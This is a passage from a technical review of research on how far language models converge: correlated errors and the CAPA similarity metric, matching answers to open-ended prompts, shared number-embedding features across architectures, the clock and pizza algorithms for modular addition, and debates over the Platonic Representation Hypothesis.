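In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

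A fair comparison has to allow for accuracy as well. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a measure called CAPA. If *c* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often they would agree by chance, CAPA is (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *k* options, chance agreement is

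*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

The first term covers both being right and the second covers both picking the same wrong option. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not just their top choices.) Here are two invented pairs answering four-option questions:

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of each model** | 90% | 60% |
| **Observed agreement** | 85% | 65% |
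| **Chance agreement** | 81.3% | 41.3% |
| **CAPA** | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Among real models, the more accurate ones are more alike, even after taking accuracy into account. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. They measured similarity with CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found that it rose with accuracy. Without this adjustment, strong models could look more alike than weak ones just because they agree more often. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

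CAPA still treats all wrong options as equally attractive, and they rarely are. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, models with nothing else in common may all choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 of their 38 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. Suppose two models are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.09/0.51, or 18%, of the cases where at least one was. If other models that miss these questions choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the pair would be expected to share a wrong answer in about 11% of those cases, and only agreement above that rate counts.

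On average, some excess agreement remained, but it was about half as large among pairs of models whose writing differed most in its sequential patterns. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of these patterns by how much better two models' texts compress together than separately. But their baseline assumes that each model's errors are independent across questions. If some questions are hard for every model, this will produce part of the excess.

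Mistakes in the tests could also contribute. When an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to make the same error. This would affect the most accurate models most, since they make few real errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of the confident errors it found in both GPT and Claude models, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

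Whatever their cause, shared errors limit how much combining models can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

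### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests have no correct answer, so there is no obvious reason for different models to give the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between different models' responses was between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

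Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared these scores only with responses to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, whatever they say. Using the original responses, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it does. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models themselves, 80.5% of the answers included the river metaphor.

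*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) gives an average similarity of 0.75 between different models answering the same requests, compared with 0.66 between different people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, also found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the responses. One such test asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. According to a review in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists.

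Models show these similarities by default, but prompting can reduce them. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the style of a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

### Why this agreement is not independent

In most of the game experiments, the algorithms started from separate random weights and gathered their own experience. Language models have much more in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many learn from overlapping web text, especially collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also tend to have similar architectures, and their developers use similar methods to turn them into assistants. A model that calls time a river may only be repeating a metaphor people have used since antiquity.

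Some models also learn from text that other models wrote, either because developers use it deliberately or because it is now common on the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest this, along with shared data, as a possible cause of the similarity they found, but they could not test it because companies keep training details private. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly for this reason, which helps only if models don't learn from other developers' models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public statement linking the two, but a hidden connection seems much more likely than independent convergence.

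Models can also share a mistake because their training objective rewards it, rather than because they are stuck in a local optimum like the one in Seaquest. If people often write down a misconception, a model that predicts text well should give it a high probability. Repeating the misconception is then close to the best strategy for the training objective, even though it fails the test. Models that learn from the same people might agree on such mistakes more as they get better at prediction.

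## Do different architectures learn the same features?

Two language models can give the same wrong answer without computing it in the same way. To compare how models work inside, researchers look for *features*, which are properties of the input that a network's activity encodes, and *circuits*, which are connected groups of units that compute something from those features. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) proposed that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits, a claim called *universality*. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to this essay, which showed that different image-recognition networks have similar early layers.

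In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) state the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The shared design and data could explain most of that similarity, so comparing different architectures is a harder test of convergence.

### Spikes and remainders

A language model first replaces each token with a learned list of numbers, called a *token embedding*. The Llama 3 models represent each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how very different models embed these whole numbers.

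Take one coordinate of the embedding and plot it against the number. If it is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, it repeats every two steps, so it has period 2. A Fourier transform measures how strongly the coordinates repeat at each period *T*:

**F**(1/*T*) = (1/√*N*) Σ **e**(*n*) exp(−2π*in*/*T*),

where **e**(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n* and *N* is 1,000. The squared length of **F** is the *power* at that period, and a *spike* is a period with visibly more power than its neighbours.

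Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, which they call *spectral convergence*. The systems included Transformers, the dominant architecture, which use *attention* to let each token draw directly on earlier ones; Mamba and other models that carry a fixed-size memory from token to token; and older methods such as GloVe that learn only word embeddings. The spikes appear even without a model, if each number is represented only by how often it occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often, so the counts vary with the last digit.

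A spike at period 10 might suggest that a model has sorted numbers by their last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the remainder from the embedding. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which, like CAPA, corrects for chance. Random guessing has an accuracy of 1/*T*, which corresponds to a score of 0, and a perfect score is 100. *Geometric convergence* means that different models arrange their embeddings so that a linear probe can read the remainders.

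The main comparison used a Transformer, Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) and an LSTM (a recurrent design from 1997). Each had about 300 million weights and was trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The Transformer reached a kappa of 96 for *T* = 2 and 85 for *T* = 10, while Gated DeltaNet reached 95 and 78. The LSTM stayed at chance, although it had more power at period 10 than the Transformer.

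### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the gap. If you sort the numbers into *T* groups by their remainder when divided by *T* and average the embeddings in each group, the total power at period *T* and its harmonics (*T*/2, *T*/3 and so on) depends only on how far apart those averages are. A probe has to classify individual numbers, so its accuracy also depends on how widely the embeddings scatter around their group's average.

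The proof uses a one-dimensional embedding. Write each number as *n* = *mT* + *r*, where *r* is the remainder, and place it at

*e*(*n*) = *Ar* + *Bm*.

For 37 with *T* = 10, *r* is 7 and *m* is 3. *A* sets the distance between the group averages and therefore the power at period *T*. *B* sets the scatter within each group and doesn't affect that power.

With *A* = 5 and *B* = 0.03, numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23. A linear probe can separate all ten groups. With *B* = 50, the number 3 is still at 15, but 13 is at 65 and 23 is at 115, and numbers with every other last digit lie between them. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten intervals, one per answer, and any long interval contains all ten last digits about equally often. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1/*T* + (*T* − 1)/*N*, or 10.9%, even though the power at period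 10 hasn't changed.

However, the theorem is about power, and a period can have power without a visible spike. In the second example, *e*(*n*) is 5*n*, an ordinary number line, and neighbouring periods have about as much power as period 10. The LSTM is better evidence than the construction because it has visible spikes and the probe still fails.

The theorem also states that no linear probe can beat chance if the power is zero, which is slightly too strong. Suppose 0, 2, 4 and 6 lie at −3, 1, 1 and 1, while 1, 3, 5 and 7 lie at 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, but a linear probe that guesses "even" for positive values and "odd" for negative ones is right six times out of eight. The statement does hold for logistic regression fitted to all the numbers, which is the kind of linear probe the experiments used.

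In the LSTM, the scatter within groups is 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest, and it obscures the periodic signal. Fisher's discriminant compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, along the direction that best separates the groups. By this measure, the LSTM's groups are about a hundredth as separated as the Transformer's.

### Changing the data, the architecture and the optimizer

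The researchers next changed the training data while keeping the Transformer and its training procedure fixed. The table gives the probe's kappa for *T* = 10.

| Change to the training data | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Only 64 tokens of context | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
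| Only two tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random from the overall frequencies | About 0 |

The spikes remained after every change, including the last, which destroys any relation between a number and its surroundings. They therefore come from how often each number occurs in the data, and a model can have them without any skill with numbers. The readable remainders come from several sources, including surrounding words and other nearby numbers. Removing either of these lowers the score but doesn't eliminate it.

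The unaltered model also learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. This is only weak evidence that the geometry itself helps, because the second model also missed everything else it could have learned about numbers from text.

Kappa measures how easily a linear probe can read a remainder from the embedding, so a low score doesn't mean the remainder is missing. The unaltered Transformer scored 85.4 for *T* = 10 but only 63.5 for *T* = 5. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so the embedding contained that information in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read.

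The next comparison changed the architecture and the *optimizer*, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Mamba-2 is another recent recurrent design. These are again kappas for *T* = 10:

| Architecture | Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not tested | About 0 |

Neither optimizer was better for every architecture. The main comparison was not entirely fair, because the LSTM was smaller than the others, with 232 million weights, and the scores of 96 and 95 came from models trained with Muon. The AdamW column gives a fairer comparison and still shows a large gap.

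Much of the LSTM's failure came from its lack of residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. With them, the LSTM reached 85 for *T* = 2 and 39 for *T* = 10. Recurrence doesn't explain the failure, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. "Architecture" can therefore mean a single component that many otherwise different designs share.

Larger models converge further. In eight published models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights, probes for the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 stayed near chance in seven of the models but scored 84.4 in DeepSeek-V3, the largest.

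### How the tokenizer creates remainders

Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers from scratch on addition, with no ordinary text. Long numbers are split into three-digit tokens, so adding 456 and 789 in one position gives 1,245, and the model has to output 245 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. On sums of up to nine digits, models trained with either optimizer developed the spikes, and probes on them were nearly perfect.

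When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around at 1,000. The embeddings depended on the optimizer and the random initialization, and the probes stayed near chance. That comparison changed more than the tokenizer, since there were only about 500,000 possible sums and the models saw each about a thousand times. A better control used six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Spikes and readable remainders appeared with the tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit tokens, but not with the one that kept most numbers whole.

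The number base also mattered. Addition in base 10 led to readable remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and addition in base 15 led to readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 led to none. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because 10 and 15 can each be split into two smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, which gives the model smaller independent problems to solve, while 16 can't. The results fit this explanation, but three bases are a limited test of it.

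### Clocks and pizzas

These experiments examine how models store numbers, but modular addition is simple enough that researchers can also try to work out the whole procedure a network uses. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms, both of which arrange the numbers around a circle.

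The *clock* algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Networks store coordinates instead of angles, so they need an identity such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and attention can do the multiplication of coordinates this involves.

The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15 degrees from the centre. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1 o'clock, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the circle like a pizza. This method needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

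The pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers. On a clock face, the midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate when the researchers left it only one circle and 91.4% with three.

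The algorithm depended on the architecture. When attention was fixed so that it treated all tokens equally, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As attention became stronger, the networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. All these networks correctly answered every sum held back for testing. Only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks passed the test for circular embeddings, so the two algorithms do not describe most of the solutions.

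Later work has weakened this apparent counterexample to universality. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by trying every input, without explaining how the network performed it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and the solutions learned by networks without attention are all versions of one algorithm.

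The paper's explanation starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. A prime such as 59 can't be broken up in this way, but a network can do something similar. Each unit responds to a wave of one frequency, so it is active for a set of similar answers. Units with different frequencies pick out different sets, and only the correct answer is in all of them. The number of frequencies needed grows only in proportion to log *n*. By the paper's formula, five random frequencies are enough for *n* = 59, and nine for *n* = 10,000, to give the correct answer a 90% chance of leading by at least a tenth of the maximum score.

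McCracken and colleagues allow that clocks and pizzas could be different ways of carrying out this algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the two are nearly the same. They analysed the inputs to the units after the attention layer in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs, when plotted, formed the same disc, the shape expected from the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of other networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

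One exception was a network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its first layer formed a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of solution because flattening the torus in a suitable direction gives the disc. The mathematics is correct, but treating the two shapes as equivalent makes universality easier to satisfy. The disc lacks information that the torus keeps, so the later layers of the two networks have to do different things.

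The later papers make a good case that the architectures have more in common than the 2023 account suggested. But some difference remains, because the clock and pizza networks also differed in how their outputs responded to small changes in each input.

### Transformers and state-space models

Language models are too complicated for anyone to work out their whole procedure, so researchers compare individual features. Single units make poor features because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.

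Wang and colleagues used this method to compare Pythia, a Transformer, with Mamba, which is a *state-space model*, a kind of recurrent network. The two models were similar in size and had the same training data and tokenizer. For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the Mamba feature whose activity was most strongly correlated with it over a million tokens:

| Pythia's features matched with those from | Average best correlation |
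|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with a second autoencoder | 0.81 |

The average match between Pythia and Mamba was only 0.02 lower than that between two Pythias trained from different random starts. Mamba has twice as many layers, and so had twice as many candidates for the best match, which may have slightly inflated its score. Most of the closest matches were simple features that respond to a particular word or punctuation mark, and more complex features matched less well.

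Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report a much more striking result, that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with Pythia's. Their measure is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even in the best pair, both features were active on only 41% of the tokens where either was. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52% of tokens would pass the threshold by chance. Sparse features should be active much less often than that, but without scores for randomly paired features, the 99.98% is very weak evidence that the two models learn the same features.

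Similar features can still belong to different circuits. *Induction* is the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when it sees A again. In Transformers, one part of the attention mechanism attaches information about each token to the token after it, and a later part uses this to look up what followed the current token last time. Wang and colleagues found a similar two-stage circuit in Mamba. Its first stage is a *short convolution*, which mixes each token with the few before it. But Mamba stores the pair one position later than it needs to, for no reason that they could identify.

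In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested the circuits by interfering with them. They trained small models to read a list of letter-number pairs followed by one of the letters, and to give the number paired with that letter. For "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", the answer is 3. They then corrupted the first C and restored the model's original activity at one position at a time. If restoring it at the 3 brought back the right answer, the model must have stored the pair there.

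Restoring activity at the 3 worked for the Transformer and for Based, a design that combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. The largest versions gave the right answer probabilities of 100% and 98.5%. Mamba reached 90.3%, but restoring its activity at the 3 did nothing, and it recovered only when its activity was restored at the final C. Inside Mamba's layers, the short convolution had usually moved the information about C to the next letter, F. Arora and colleagues still count this as induction, because Mamba first links the pair and then looks it up. The models therefore share a two-stage procedure but store the link in different places.

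Mamba could not learn the task without its short convolution. It did learn a second task without the convolution, one where the paired items could be far apart, and in that case it stored the link where the Transformer does. So Mamba can use the Transformer's mechanism, but whether it does depends on the task and the short convolution.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives another reason not to treat a mechanism as characteristic of an architecture. When models had to track whether a count was odd or even, the answer became readable gradually across a Transformer's layers, but mostly at the last layer in Mamba and other recurrent networks. When they had to track the depth of nested brackets, the answer was readable from the Transformer's first layer and became readable gradually across the layers of the recurrent networks.

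Even a single model may use more than one circuit for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified on one version of a task often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another version. Two models could therefore seem to have different circuits only because researchers tested them on different examples.

### Which factor each experiment isolates

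| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, altered text | Data | Architecture, optimizer, loss | Number frequencies cause the spikes, and context makes remainders readable |
| Fu and colleagues, four architectures | Architecture | Data, loss | Design affects whether remainders are readable |
| Fu and colleagues, six-digit addition | Tokenizer | Architecture, type of sum | Splitting numbers creates a need for remainders |
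| Zhong and colleagues | Strength of attention, width | Task, accuracy | Design affects the computation, though later work disputes how much |
| Wang and colleagues | Architecture | Data, tokenizer, loss | Design has little effect on most features the autoencoders find |
| Arora and colleagues | Architecture, single components | Data, loss | Design affects where a model stores a link |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the objective. Wang and colleagues found very similar features in models that shared both a loss and a training set, so either could be responsible. In the work on numbers, the spikes can't be due to predicting text, because simple counts have them too. Readable remainders are more plausibly due to it, but word2vec, an older method with a different loss, also learned them to some extent from the same 10 billion tokens, with a kappa of 29.3 for *T* = 10. Word2vec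 also differs from the Transformer in architecture, so the gap between its score and the Transformer's 85.4 can't be attributed to the loss alone. To separate the effects of loss and architecture, someone would have to train one architecture on the same text with several different losses and probe the number embeddings of each model.

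## Are large models converging on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they have different architectures and objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a cat and a sentence about a cat are both shadows in this sense, and a good enough model of either should recover the reality behind them. If so, models can converge without a shared objective because their data comes from the same world, and it would be less important to separate the effect of a shared objective from the effect of shared data.

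### The case for the hypothesis

Besides the multitask argument, that each added task leaves fewer solutions, Huh and colleagues made arguments from capacity and simplicity. A larger network can approximate more functions, so two large networks are more likely than two small ones to come close to the best function for their data, whatever their architectures. Networks also tend to learn simple functions over complicated ones that fit equally well, and Huh and colleagues expected this tendency to be stronger in larger networks. Both arguments concern the function a network computes, but the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied could compute the same function with many different hidden-layer representations. A preference for simplicity would therefore have to constrain the hidden layers too.

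Huh and colleagues also gave an idealised proof for *contrastive* objectives, which train a model to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. It relies on pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))].

If cats and whiskers each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.005/0.0001), or about 3.9. A model that minimises certain contrastive losses, with no limit on what it can represent, gives each pair a similarity equal to its PMI plus a constant. Image and text models would therefore learn the same similarities if their data had the same co-occurrences. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the co-occurrences may differ. Real models also have only a few thousand dimensions to represent co-occurrences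 among billions of items. It also isn't clear that the result applies to language models, which learn by predicting the next token.

The main evidence was a test on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model put the same items close together. For each item *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the *k* items that one model represents as most similar to it, and *B*ᵢ the *k* items that the other model does. The *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* for *n* items is

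overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*.

With *k* = 10, language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the overlap was still small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with three billion weights. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Koepke and colleagues also found that the upward trend levelled off among recent language models.

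Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure used earlier for pairs of networks, compares every similarity instead of only the closest ones. After subtracting each unit's average activity, let *K* and *L* be the two models' tables of pairwise similarities. Then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over the whole table. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables if each is written out as one long list. Moving a truck twice as far from all the animals would lower CKA but might leave every animal's nearest neighbours unchanged. Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA, which is one reason they relied on neighbours.

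### How unrelated models can look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer.

Suppose two networks represent the same 1,001 inputs by giving each one 1,000 random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's similarity to itself is a sum of 1,000 squares, or about 1,000. Its similarity to any other input is random, typically about 32 in size (√1,000). Each network's similarity table therefore has about a thousand large entries on its diagonal and about a million small entries elsewhere, and the squares of each group add up to about a billion. The diagonals of the two tables match, because every input is similar to itself in both networks, while the products of the other entries roughly cancel.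 CKA is then about one billion divided by two billion, or one half, although the networks are unrelated.

For random data of this kind, the chance level of CKA is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n* − 1), where *d* is the number of units. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on width:

| Units | Inputs | CKA by chance | Ten-neighbour overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
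| 100 | 1,001 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 1,001 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10,001 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Real activity usually varies much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. That level depends on the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation.

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around chance level, the highest would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above chance for the shallower models and 3.2 for the deeper ones. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours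 deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with a randomly chosen caption, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again take the highest score over all pairs of layers. Repeating this many times shows what scores unrelated inputs would produce. If *τ* is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

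max[(*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), 0],

where *s* is the original score. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Models also disagreed on the distances between nearby items, even when they agreed on which items were nearby. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that models are converging on which items are near each other, and called this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

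The result for neighbours supports the original paper, whose main evidence was neighbour overlap, but the result for CKA is less secure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating the highest score over many layers can remove a real trend. Suppose two models' early layers have a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while their late layers have a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. The highest unshuffled score is 0.50, from the early layers, but the highest shuffled score will usually be about 0.40, from the late ones. Calibration then gives 0.17, whereas calibrating the early layers alone would have given 0.44.

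Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or weakened sharply in families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

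This doesn't establish global convergence either. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The direction of a trend can also depend on how researchers prepare the data, even for neighbour overlap, which is robust to calibration. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

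### Broad categories and fine detail

With only 1,024 images, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only one sports car, a vision model might match its photograph to one of a lorry, and a language model would likewise match their captions. The models would agree because the set contained no closer match. In a larger set, the vision model might match the photograph to one of a car in the same pose, while the language model matched the caption to one naming the same make of car.

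Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 1,024 items and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million image-caption pairs, the ten-neighbour overlap between DINOv2 and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still about 800 times the chance level, but more than 99% of the neighbours differed. Agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed fairly stable. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions removed the disagreement between images and text.

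Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to scale. Ten neighbours make up about 1% of a set of 1,024 but less than one in a million of a set of 15 million, so the larger test measures much finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues' own results support this, because overlap stayed stable when they increased *k* to keep it at 1% of the collection.

The reply explains why the score fell, but it doesn't show that the stronger form of convergence holds. Two identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues increased a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384, and the typical ten-neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap hardly changed between language models of the same design trained from different random starts. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on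 broad categories but much less on the arrangement within them. Models that share a design and training data can agree on both.

### Relations without distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted local agreement with global agreement, but their measures also differed in how they treated similarity. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA depends on how similar they are. To separate these two differences, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, added a global measure based on which items are linked. They found each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. Distances determine which links are in each tree but are ignored when the trees are compared.

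This overlap also rose with model size after calibration, and it was above chance in all 204 pairs of vision and language models. You and colleagues concluded that models converge in their global relations as well as their local ones. They then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log *D* − log *D*′|/*τ*),

where *D* and *D*′ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and *τ* is now the tolerance for differences in length. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for *τ* = 1, 0.39 for *τ* = 0.1 and 0.00007 for *τ* = 0.01. At those three settings, the average score for the trees fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its unweighted value. The score for neighbours fell almost as much. Any stricter test will lower the scores, but the trend with model size also flattened, so larger models were not clearly converging on the same distances.

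The evidence that models agree on global relations is weaker than it appears, because most of the measured agreement is about nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, provided that no two distances are equal. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models usually shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the results did not establish a trend with model size.

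In their general theory, Shi and colleagues rank these tests by how much agreement they require. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on every item's nearest neighbours and on the spanning tree. The reverse implications don't hold. For example, if one model puts three pairs of items at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another puts them at 1, 4 and 9, the order is the same but the geometry is different. Two studies using different tests can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models and both be correct.

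### Why models might share neighbours

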